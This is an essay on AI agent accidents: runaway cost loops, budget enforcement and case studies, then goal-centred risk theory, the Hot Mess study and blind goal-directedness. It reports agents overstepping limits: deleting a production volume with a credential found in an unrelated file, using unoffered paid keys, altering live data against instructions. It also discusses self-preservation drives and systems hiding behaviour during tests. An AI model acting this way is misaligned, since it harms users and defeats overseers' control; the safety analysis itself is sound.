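Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose work falls in the first group will see an almost perfect record and may trust the agent with a job of the same length from the second. Retrying that job won't help, just as it didn't help the accounting agent with its corrupted value.

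A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. An agent that wastes an afternoon with a wrong answer scores zero, and so does one that deletes a database. The deletion may be impossible to undo, because skill at recovering from errors doesn't help once the backups are gone. Greater competence can also make a false belief more dangerous. When o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly, it became useless but also harmless. A model that could work reliably for a simulated year might have kept acting on its mistake.

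Better agents also get more work. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a destructive mistake and a company starts 200 runs a day. It can expect about seven such accidents a year. If the next model halves the risk and the company responds by starting four times as many runs, it can expect about 15 a year.

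## What the cases share, how they differ and what would have stopped them

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but the damage from each one depends on what the agent can access and how long it can run. Most of the accidents began with a small fault, such as a file missing from one server, a corrupted value or a late delivery.

| Case | Trigger | What made it grow | Missing limit | Time until noticed or stopped | Loss | Strength of the source |
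|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | The router kept ordering without counting trades | A comparison of orders sent with orders received | Stopped after about 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Strong: regulator's findings, untested in court |
| AWS, 2025 | Two programs updating the same entry | Timed-out renewals went back into the queue | A throttle based on waiting work | Cause found within 50 minutes | About 14.5 hours of disruption | Good: the company's own detailed account |
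| Accounting agent | One corrupted value | Each error led to another correction | A cap on attempts or cost per record | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Weak: Mandiant, firm unnamed |
| DN42 scan, 2026 | A request to scan a network | Repeated copies of rented servers | A quota or spending cap on the AWS key | About a day | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | Mixed: public chat logs, operator's own figures |
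| Market research agents, 2025 | A request for clarification | Two agents kept answering each other | A budget for the conversation | 11 days or four weeks | $47,000 | Very weak: one vendor's story |
| Codex session s07, 2026 | An instruction to finish a batch | Its program made 1,917 paid requests | A separate key with its own budget | Unclear; the requests took place on one day | About $453 | Fair: one user's detailed logs |
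| Codex goal mode, 2026 | Waiting for sub-agents | The scaffold restarted the model after every turn | A pause between checks | 48 minutes | Roughly 52 million tokens | Fair: private logs, public code |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A credential mismatch | One call removed the data and hid its backups | A narrower key and delayed deletion | Minutes, after a nine-second deletion | Missing bookings; data later recovered | Good: both companies agree on the main facts |
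| Replit, 2025 | Possibly empty query results | The agent could change live data | Separate test and live databases | Unclear | Over 1,200 executives' records, later recovered | Good: user's posts, confirmed by Replit |
| Codex home directory, 2026 | Confusion between two folders | One command deleted a whole folder | An active sandbox | After the deletion | Users' files | Good: OpenAI confirmed the fault |
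| Vending-Bench, 2025 | A late delivery | Later messages built on the first mistake | A fresh check of the inventory | Never, in 1,076 messages | $24, simulated | Strong, but only a simulation |

No system in the table effectively limited the step that did the damage, though many had limits of some kind. Knight capped prices and positions, the DN42 operator's key was due to expire the following week, and Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing.

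The cases differ most in whether the damaging step failed. The accounting agent's corrections failed each time, but Knight's orders, the DN42 agent's deployments and s07's requests all succeeded, so a program that checked only for errors would not have flagged them.

The two largest agent bills also have the weakest sources. The better-documented bills are much smaller, so $50,000 is a poor guide to what a runaway agent usually costs.

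### Loss as rate multiplied by time

For accidents that build up, a rough rule is

loss ≈ rate × time until stopped.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The accounting agent made more than 250 calls a minute, at a cost of roughly $830. The DN42 agent's servers and other services cost about $272 an hour, or $4.50 a minute.

The rule also gives the time available to respond. Keeping each loss below $1,000 would have required stopping the DN42 agent within about 3 hours and 40 minutes, the accounting agent within 72 seconds and Knight's router within six thousandths of a second. A person with a prompt alert could have stopped the DN42 agent in time. The accounting agent needed a limit enforced by software, and Knight needed a check on each order before it left the router.

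Faster alerts would not always have helped. They could have saved the DN42 operator money, but Knight's staff overlooked the warnings they received, and AWS's outage lasted for hours after engineers repaired the original fault.

The rule assumes a steady rate, so it understates how much stopping early saves when the rate is rising. If an agent rereads its whole record at every step, its bill grows with the square of the number of steps, and stopping it halfway saves about three quarters of the bill. If the number of agents doubles every minute, stopping them a minute earlier halves the total.

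A deletion doesn't fit the rule. Crane noticed PocketOS's loss within minutes, but Railway's server had needed only nine seconds to delete the volume, so the deletion was complete before anyone could respond. A better approximation for such cases is

loss ≈ value of what the agent can delete × share that nobody can restore.

Detecting a deletion quickly helps recover the data only if the service keeps deleted data for a while. But the disruption grows with time, since each hour without bookings caused PocketOS's customers more trouble.

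### Khan's catalogue of overspending

These accidents are a handful that attracted attention, so a larger collection is a useful check. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of overspending from public bug reports on GitHub. Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars and kept the 21 that offered a budget setting or already had a complaint about runaway costs. Khan then searched their bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 reports found.

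Only 63 of the 110 entries are confirmed overruns that users reported. In another 28, a project's maintainers admit that a limit was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for a budget feature and 5 are borderline. Khan's eight groups cover all 110.

| Group | What goes wrong | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | A failed step leads to more paid attempts | 27 |
| Cost observability | The software reports spending wrongly or not at all | 22 |
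| Context amplification | The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Storage amplification | Stored data grows and raises costs | 13 |
| Missing budget | The software has no overall budget, or one that stops working | 12 |
| Delegation fan-out | Several sub-agents overspend a shared budget | 11 |
| Dropped provider options | The software ignores a setting meant for the model provider | 6 |
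| Multimodal cost | Images or other media inflate the input | 6 |

Many incidents fit more than one group. A second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Token Budget Overruns*, Vaughan's blog post about the catalogue, lists eight groups, most of which don't appear in Khan's paper.

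Retries make up about a quarter of the entries, the same share as among the confirmed failures in Hou and colleagues' scan of public code. Poor information about costs comes second. It also played a part in the DN42 and s07 cases, where the operators learned of the spending from their bills.

The reported losses are modest. The largest Khan describes is about $2,150, and it dominates the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code kept compacting its record. Companies have little reason to describe an expensive accident on a public bug tracker, so larger losses may be missing.

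The catalogue can't provide an accident rate because Khan could not count the runs that went well. Companies that run agents or sell access to models might be able to count them. Khan also chose projects partly because they had cost complaints, then searched those projects for more complaints.

To reduce this bias, Khan took a second sample of 20 popular agent projects without requiring a complaint about costs. Khan read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports and found likely cases in 12 projects. This suggests the problem extends beyond the original 21, but it doesn't mean that 60% of agents overspend, because a project counts the same whether it has one complaint in a million runs or one in a hundred.

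Khan also found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before a user paid for it. The method makes this almost inevitable, because users whose agents stopped in time have nothing to report.

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, has more records but also lacks a count of successful runs. According to ReversingLabs, it sorted 6,639 incidents for the 2026 edition of its list of ten main risks in applications built on language models. Practitioners' votes still determined three quarters of the ranking.

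"Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth in that edition. Invicti reports that the entry now recommends spending caps and circuit breakers for agents. All six example scenarios in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* involve an attacker, and the sentence Invicti quotes from the new entry is also about attackers. The recommended limits would work just as well on accidents, since a spending cap applies whatever causes the spending. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. Cohen added that limiting chat requests is no longer enough, because one request can lead to hundreds of operations.

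### A check before each paid call

The simplest limit, a cap on turns, counts model calls but ignores their price. A cost counter is more precise, but it usually adds the price after the call returns. A program can instead reserve the money before making the call. If a call has i input tokens at price p and at most o output tokens at price q, the program allows it only when

i·p + o·q ≤ budget remaining.

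It returns any unused money to the budget when the reply arrives.

Khan compared these methods on an agent that had a two-cent budget and kept retrying a failing task. Three toolkits that capped turns and two programs that counted costs each overspent in all 30 runs, while a program that reserved the money before spending it never overspent. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than a single run would, but the reserving program also stayed within budget in a further 160 runs with more varied model output.

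The comparison makes cost counters look worse than they would in most accidents, because two cents pays for very few calls. A counter that acts after each call lets one extra call through. For the accounting agent, that call would have cost about $3.30 on top of whatever cap the firm had chosen, so either a counter or reservation would have prevented most of the $50,000 bill. Reservation matters more when many calls run at once, because with 100 calls in progress, the counter could have let spending exceed the cap by about $330.

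Neither method, applied only to model calls, would have stopped the DN42 agent. To reserve money for a server, a program must also know how long the server will run. Suppose the scaffold shut down every server after two hours. At roughly $2.50 an hour each, the program would have reserved $25 for the five servers and another $25 for each further set of five. A $50 budget would have blocked the third set before AWS had calculated any charges.

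### A budget for each run

Many companies rely on a monthly spending cap, but a monthly cap is too large for a single run. A team that normally spends $20,000 a month needs a cap above that amount. One agent could use it all on the first day, and the cap would then lock out everyone else for the rest of the month. Some caps also act too late to stop a runaway agent. In an August 2026 post about its open-source tool TokenOps, Microsoft argues that all monthly caps have this problem because the total is known only after the run has finished, but some services check spending as each request arrives.

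TokenOps gives each run its own budget and attaches the run's identity to every model call, including calls by agents in other processes. Before each call, it checks how much the run has spent. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the limit on the reply's length or halts the run until an operator resumes it. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so they don't depend on the model following an instruction to stop.

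Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials. The average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These figures don't show whether the answers were as good, because an agent can finish more cheaply by giving up on a difficult question. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't detect whether an answer is correct.

An early version had a bug that let a run exceed its budget. A research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent in a separate process, and the run had a budget of $2. Each process kept its own count of spending, starting from zero, so each could spend $2. The tests passed because neither agent exceeded its own limit. If the 781 agents in the earlier branching example kept separate counts, they could spend $1,562 on a $2 budget. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into a shared ledger.

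A shared count can still fail if several agents check it at once. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each needed one call that cost 23 units. All three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so all three went ahead and spent 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials.

A lock prevented the overspending by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money. But the program reserved 31 units per call to be safe, so the 60-unit budget allowed only one call, although two would have cost 46. Splitting the budget equally among the three sub-agents allowed no calls, because each received only 20 units. With the same split of a 100-unit budget, each received 33 and all three finished.

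A properly shared budget would have limited Codex's abnormal task splitting, however many sub-tasks it created. It would also have stopped the $47,000 conversation, if that story is true, even if nothing detected that the agents were repeating themselves.

### Detecting steps that achieve nothing

A spending cap stops a runaway loop only after the loop has wasted the whole budget. Another TokenOps rule can act sooner. When an agent repeats an action and keeps getting the same result, the rule adds a correction to the agent's context, then halts the run if the repetition continues. The goal-mode agent that kept checking its sub-agents would probably have triggered this rule, but halting the run would have been wrong because the sub-agents were still working and the agent only needed to wait.

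Checks for repetition also miss agents that vary their attempts, as many of the bug-fixing agents described earlier did. Counting finished work is more reliable. Suppose the accounting agent normally spent $5 on each record, and the scaffold stopped it after $50 without a completed one. At $3.30 a call, it would have stopped after about 15 calls, however it worded them. The same kind of rule would have caught the Codex sessions that made 25,660 model calls without completing an image, but it would have let s07 continue because s07's requests were producing results.

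This approach requires a program that can check whether work is finished without relying on the agent's report. That is fairly easy for ledger entries or images, but much harder for research, where a week of failed attempts may be useful.

The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute. *BAGEN*, a study by Lin and colleagues that Vaughan cites, found that leading models were too optimistic and continued expensive tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. Models that were good at the tasks were only slightly better at judging their budgets.

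### Permissions, delayed deletion and handing over

Narrow permissions can prevent a cheap but destructive tool call, which spending limits do little to prevent. A key that could change web addresses but not delete storage would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and s07 could not have made its requests without read access to the keys in `.env`.

Citadelo reports that OWASP recommends giving agents few tools, limiting what each tool can do, and avoiding open-ended ones such as a command line. Coding agents can hardly work without a command line, so they need to run it in a sandbox. Permissions also do little to stop an agent from repeating a permitted action, as with the accounting agent, which was allowed to make each of its 15,000 calls.

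In the ReversingLabs article, Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argues against adding more gates in front of agents. He reasons that an agent's behaviour differs on every run, so nobody can approve it all in advance, and he prefers systems that detect failures quickly and learn from them. This makes sense for overspending, where faster detection reduces the loss, but it helps much less with a deletion that takes nine seconds. Restricting permissions also doesn't require anyone to predict an agent's behaviour. PocketOS could have ruled out deletions with a narrower key without foreseeing that an agent would try to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume.

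Some agents have to be allowed to delete things. Delaying each deletion gives people time to reverse an agent's mistakes. Since Crane noticed the loss within minutes, even a one-hour delay would have been enough. The delay has to cover every way of deleting data, which Railway's original delay did not. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted data. The main drawbacks are extra storage and a wait for anyone who needs the data gone at once.

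An agent can also hand a problem to a person when it meets an error it can't explain. That would have been appropriate for the corrupted value, the credential mismatch and the missing vending machine stock. The accounting agent could reasonably have done so after three failed attempts. At PocketOS, waiting for failed attempts would have been too late, because the deletion was the attempted fix. The scaffold therefore also needs to hand over to a person before certain actions, such as deleting live data or using a credential from outside the task.

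The scaffold should then keep the agent stopped until somebody answers, unlike the one that let an agent ask for permission all night. Requests also need to be rare enough that users read them instead of switching to automatic approval.

### What hard limits cost and what they miss

A hard cap can block useful work that the operator could afford. Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents. The program completed 22 and refused 18, leaving almost a cent unspent, enough for about five more tasks at their average cost. But the program reserved slightly over a cent for each task, more than five times what a task actually cost, so it refused to start another.

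More accurate estimates reduce this waste. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brought the reservation to within about 10% of the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. With some models, the provider also bills for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, which makes a safe reservation harder to calculate. The waste is less serious for a single agent with a large budget, since a $50 budget with reservations of $1 per call leaves at most about $1 unused.

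Stopping a useful run halfway can do harm, for instance if the agent has changed only half of a ledger. Microsoft treats halting as a last resort for this reason. A scaffold can reduce the risk by reserving part of the budget to finish or reverse the current change, then saving the run so that a person can resume it. A false alarm would then only delay the job.

A limit inside the agent's own program may also fail to cover other programs that the agent starts. Codex has an optional token budget for a whole session, including sub-agents, and Vaughan recommends using it to guard against runaway costs. That budget would not have counted the requests from s07's Python programs, because they went directly to the API.

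Khan acknowledges the same weakness in budgets enforced by client software, and recommends also setting a limit at the model provider. A provider can refuse every request made with a key, whichever program sends it. Such limits usually cover a whole account or key, so they work best when each agent has its own key and can't read any other. The client software's budget is still useful for dividing the amount the provider allows among runs and sub-agents.

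Inner limits also depend on accurate usage reports. In Khan's simulation, two thirds of sessions overspent when the provider reported only half of their actual cost. Khan also cites four bug reports from the toolkit Pydantic AI in which the usage figure was missing or wrong. Regularly comparing reported usage with the provider's bill would limit the damage, but only once the billing data arrives.

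The outer limit can also fail, as dev112's monthly limit with OpenAI did. An operator can test such a limit by setting it to a few cents on a spare key and sending requests until the provider refuses one.

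## Does risk analysis centred on coherent goals overlook these accidents?

A spending cap stops an agent whatever the reason for its spending. Much of the best-known writing on dangerous AI begins with the reason instead, and asks what a capable system would do in pursuit of an aim. Someone who had read only the incident reports might complain that this writing is about the wrong thing. Set out in full, the complaint has four premises:

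1. Risk analysis centred on coherent goals derives danger from a stable aim combined with capability.
2. Runaway loops and mistaken deletions do harm without a stable aim.
3. Tests for hidden aims would not find the faults that cause them.
4. Such accidents matter enough to need analysis of their own.

The Knight Capital case shows that harm doesn't require a stable aim, because the firm's router contained no AI model. The other premises are harder to judge.

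### From goals to danger

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later illustrated self-protection with a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess when it is off, it should try to stay on.

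In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system might aim only to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, because these help achieve nearly any final goal.

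The complaint therefore describes these papers correctly, but their arguments are conditional. Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to preserve itself applies to agents whose goals extend into the future and which are capable enough to recognise that reason. It doesn't follow that a system without such a goal is safe, and neither paper's argument assumes that it is. The papers would mislead only a reader who took them for a complete list of dangers.

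The goal also needn't be secret or sinister. The chess robot's goal is the job somebody gave it, so the same reasoning could apply to an agent working on a user's task, if the agent kept to it firmly enough.

In one footnote, Bostrom even derives an endless loop from a coherent goal. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them, then checks repeatedly that it has really made 32 good ones. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

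Some invented numbers show how much depends on the cost. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt about its paperclips, a correct set is worth $100 to it, and each test catches half of the remaining faults. After n tests, the next one is worth about

0.5 × 0.01 × $100 / 2ⁿ = $0.50 / 2ⁿ.

This never reaches zero. But if each test costs the agent one cent, it stops after six.

From the outside, Bostrom's paperclip agent would look much like the Codex agent that restarted 173 times to check on its sub-agents. But if somebody cut off its resources, the paperclip agent would have a reason to look for more, whereas the Codex loop ended when the model provider refused further requests.

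### Mistakes in the main risk reports

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), does cover accidents without bad aims. It describes four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, while in misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that causes harm without the system knowing that it would. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

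Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because their plan concerns only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause it. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on mistakes by AI. They also argue that if a system has defences against deliberate attack, those defences should also stop accidents.

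They allow two exceptions. An AI system doing research might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger, and competition might push armed forces to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. To reduce mistakes in general, they recommend using more capable models, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" to check each action before it takes effect, and deploying in stages.

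This is a reasonable way to divide up the work, and a $50,000 bill is below their threshold. But their confidence depends on a stated condition: "As long as we continue to apply these to AI systems". In most of the incidents, somebody had not applied them. A power company would presumably take more care than the DN42 operator, but Knight was a large regulated broker and lacked even a second check on its installation.

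The argument about defences against attack is weaker than it looks. Railway's server checked that the request to delete PocketOS's volume came with a valid token, but the agent had found one. Shah and colleagues' own plan for misaligned AI would do better here, because it treats the model as an untrusted insider and restricts its access. It might still miss the accounting agent, whose corrections were each permitted and probably looked harmless.

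Human mistakes tend to be independent of one another, but copies of an agent share a model and a scaffold, so they can fail together. Suppose 1,000 clerks each make a serious error once in 1,000 days. Their employer can plan for about one error a day. If 1,000 copies of an agent share a fault that is triggered once in 1,000 days, the average is the same, but all 1,000 errors happen on the same day. Safety practices that work for the clerks may not cope with that many errors at once.

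The line between a mistake and misalignment is less clear than the definitions suggest. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, so that a system knows about a harm if the reason for the harm lies in the model or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. By contrast, if an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, they count the joke as a mistake because the reason for the harm lies in the surroundings.

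By this standard, the PocketOS deletion looks like a mistake if the agent really had no information that the volume was in production. The DN42 agent is harder to classify, because it kept its idle servers running while writing about their mounting cost. If training had left it with a bias towards finishing tasks regardless of expense, its spending could count as misalignment even if it had no aim of its own. Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment include a loan system biased against minorities and a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user thinks. Their idea of misalignment therefore doesn't require a long-term goal, though they worry most about a system that deliberately disempowers people to achieve one.

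They largely accept the premise about tests. Their proposed safeguard against misalignment, informed oversight, means knowing everything the AI system knew when it produced an output. They write that this would not help when the harm is a side effect the system didn't know about. They add that examining the model can be enough to assess misalignment, but assessing mistakes requires looking at how people deploy it. A missing retry cap is a fault in the scaffold, so examining the model could not reveal it. Hou and colleagues found such faults by scanning code, without having to determine any model's goals.

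The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives unreliable agents more prominence. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the report, which came out on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, puts both reliability and loss of control under the heading "Risks from Malfunctions". Current methods can't eliminate failures such as invented facts and flawed code, and agents could make these worse because people have less chance to step in before harm is done. *2026 International AI Safety Report Published*, from DFKI, a German research centre whose head advised on the report, adds that agents still failed at very specific tasks and at tasks with many steps.

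The same weakness appears in the report's treatment of cyberattacks. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and could not recover from simple errors. In February these failures limited what attackers could do with agents, but they might also start an accident at a company that has given an agent access to its own systems.

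Risk analysts know about these accidents, so the stronger complaint is that they give them too little attention. Analysts can name a risk in a plan and still leave the work on it to people who have never read the plan.

### Bounded harm and critical systems

Risk analysts have good reason to give coherent goals more attention than simple loops. A simple loop does nothing to stop people from turning it off, so how long it runs, and therefore how much it costs, depends on the people and limits around it. A system with the goals that Bostrom describes could keep itself running by hiding its activity or copying itself elsewhere, and the losses it caused would then have no obvious limit.

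But a bounded loss can be enormous, as Knight's was. A loop can also be hard to stop even if it does nothing to prevent it. Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it, and AWS's outage continued long after the fault that started it had ended.

Two older approaches to accidents explain these failures without referring to goals. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly and rigidly for anyone to intervene. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because no part of the wider system enforces a necessary constraint or because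 whoever is in control misunderstands what is happening.

Perrow's description fits the AWS outage well. The two programs that started it each did roughly what their designers intended. Perrow also warned that safety devices add interactions of their own, as AWS's health checks did when they took working servers out of service.

The accounting agent fits less well, because it doesn't take a theory of complex systems to foresee that a loop with no cap might not stop. Leveson's approach is more useful there, because investigators who use it look for the missing constraint and the people who could have imposed it. It also covers mistaken beliefs, such as the PocketOS agent's apparent belief that it was working in staging. Shah and colleagues cite Leveson's work as an example of the engineering they expect to keep mistakes under control. But the method only helps if somebody applies it to the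 whole system of model, scaffold, keys and services.

How much these accidents matter depends on what people connect agents to. The well-documented losses from agents have so far been modest, but an uncapped agent that controls a power grid could do serious damage in the minutes before an operator reacts.

### The Hot Mess study

Analysts should spend more of their time on accidents if future failures are mostly inconsistent blunders than if they are mostly the steady pursuit of wrong aims. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more likely. They note that the usual misalignment scenario assumes a system that optimises for the wrong objective over a long period.

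They ran each model many times on the same question, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as

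variance / error,

which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of this formula that works on probabilities, and for programming tasks they compared which of the automatic tests each attempt passed.

The main experiments, from the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, which could partly explain this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

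The effect of model size on the consistency of errors varied with question difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models tended to make less consistent errors, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

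Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence. If bias and variance each make up half of the error, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth, and variance's share of the error falls from 50% to about 9%. Averaging helps little when an agent is about to delete a volume, because the agent can't repeat the deletion and average the results.

In their blog post, the researchers call the results "a piece of evidence" that AI failures may come to look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They still worry about developers training AI to pursue badly chosen goals.

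RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A model that rarely errs would score as almost wholly incoherent if it had tiny variance and even tinier bias, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that results from small models provide almost no evidence about a superintelligent one.

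Two of the paper's authors replied beneath the post. One conceded that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The other apologised for the hasty blog post, which the team then revised, but defended the paper. This author argued that a model is safer if its rare failures scatter than if they all point the same way, because the effects of a wrong goal that changes between runs can't build up much. The author added that a system that schemed in secret would show up as bias.

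*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the finding that answers vary more when attempts are longer. Perhaps a long argument can be found for any answer to a question, while a short one can make only one or two answers look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more whichever model made them, and the finding would reflect the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but the correlation would still be useful to someone who runs agents on long jobs.

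A bigger difficulty for loop accidents is that the measure shows whether failures repeat from run to run, and a loop can fail the same way repeatedly without having any aim. If somebody ran the accounting agent 30 times on the same corrupted value, it might well get stuck every time. If it did, all of the error would count as bias, which the paper links to systematic misalignment, even though a missing cap and a persistent error message fully explain it. The author who defended the paper accepted the point about the broken model that always gives the same answer.

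The study also didn't test whether errors within a single run depend on one another, as one author acknowledged. Sinha and colleagues' experiment on self-conditioning is better evidence on that question and more relevant to an agent that spends hours acting on its own earlier mistake.

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes sorting the failures by cause. A model may lose track of important information from early in a long context, fail to look for information that was one tool call away, or understand the situation and choose badly. The post suggests one test that repeats the important information just before the decision, and another that gives the model an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that persist in both tests would reflect the model's values. The author expects few to persist but reports no results. The scheme would suit the PocketOS case, where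 a single check on the volume might have prevented the deletion.

### Blind goal-directedness

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that pursue a task whether or not it makes sense, which it called "blind goal-directedness". The researchers, from Microsoft, the University of California, Riverside, and NVIDIA, wrote 90 tasks to provoke this behaviour on a simulated desktop computer. In a third of the tasks, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context, as when the agent is told to post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Another third are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often ran one without reading it, which deleted all the files. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible.

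Across nine models, the agents showed an intention to take the harmful action in 80.8% of cases and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The rate of intention ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Two small models rarely completed the action, mainly because they weren't able to.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents behave this way in normal use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. Another language model scored the runs. On 48 runs that people also scored, it caught every case of blind intention, but about 9% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. If the same held for all nine models, the true average would be nearer 73%. The tested models are also now old.

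The impossible tasks are the most relevant to loops. One agent scrolled endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago. Other agents had to reserve 20,000 gigabytes as a swap partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. When the graphical program rejected this, they used powerful terminal commands, which sometimes left the simulated computer unable to start. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the request was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

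When their first route failed, the agents that tried to create the partition found another instead of just repeating themselves, but nothing suggests that they had any lasting interest in partitions. Adding an instruction to pause and reflect before each step cut Opus 4's rate of blind intention from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. This fits a habit of doing whatever the user asked better than a firmly held aim, which should not give way so readily to a paragraph in the prompt.

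### Telling a goal from a loop

Getting round an obstacle is therefore weak evidence of a coherent goal by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the system also pursued the same end in contexts where nobody asked for it, and acted to prevent people from stopping it or changing what it does. Bostrom and Omohundro predict this kind of resistance from goal-directed systems, but there is no reason to expect it from a simple loop.

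| Case | Adapts to obstacles? | Recurs across contexts? | Resists being stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Barely: thousands of failed corrections | No evidence | No sign of it |
| DN42 scan | Barely: it pressed the maintainers but accepted their refusal | No evidence | No: the operator stopped it |
| Codex session s07 | Possibly: its programs used keys that nobody had offered | Untested | No sign of it |
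| PocketOS | Yes: it found a key in an unrelated file | A different model made similar searches | Untested: the deletion took nine seconds |

The accounting agent is the clearest example of a loop. Even a slightly skilled system that cared about the ledger would surely have tried something else before its 15,000th call. The DN42 agent was more flexible, but it waited for permission when members told it to, leaving its servers idle. This was a poor way to pursue a scan and an even worse way to gather resources for any other goal.

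Session s07 is the least certain of the four, because the model may not have reached any limit when it wrote its paid programs. A test for recurrence could give the same model an unrelated job, with paid keys within reach and plenty of allowance left. If the model used the keys only when a job needed them, that would suggest an ordinary programming habit. It would be much more worrying if the model collected them for no purpose.

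The PocketOS case shows why recurring behaviour needs careful interpretation. Its agent and GPT-5.6, a different company's model, both searched for credentials when a job got stuck. In both cases, the search was a means of finishing the task. Neither agent is known to have sought credentials for their own sake or used them for anything but the task. The behaviour is still dangerous and deserves its own tests.

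An experimenter can test for resistance by telling an agent that it will be shut down at noon and watching whether it copies its files or hides its work. A retry loop will carry on as before until noon and then stop. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the system that Shah and colleagues fear most would behave well whenever it suspected a test. That possibility is remote for the four incidents, which have much simpler explanations, but it limits how far anyone can rely on the test with more capable systems.

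### Coherence by degrees

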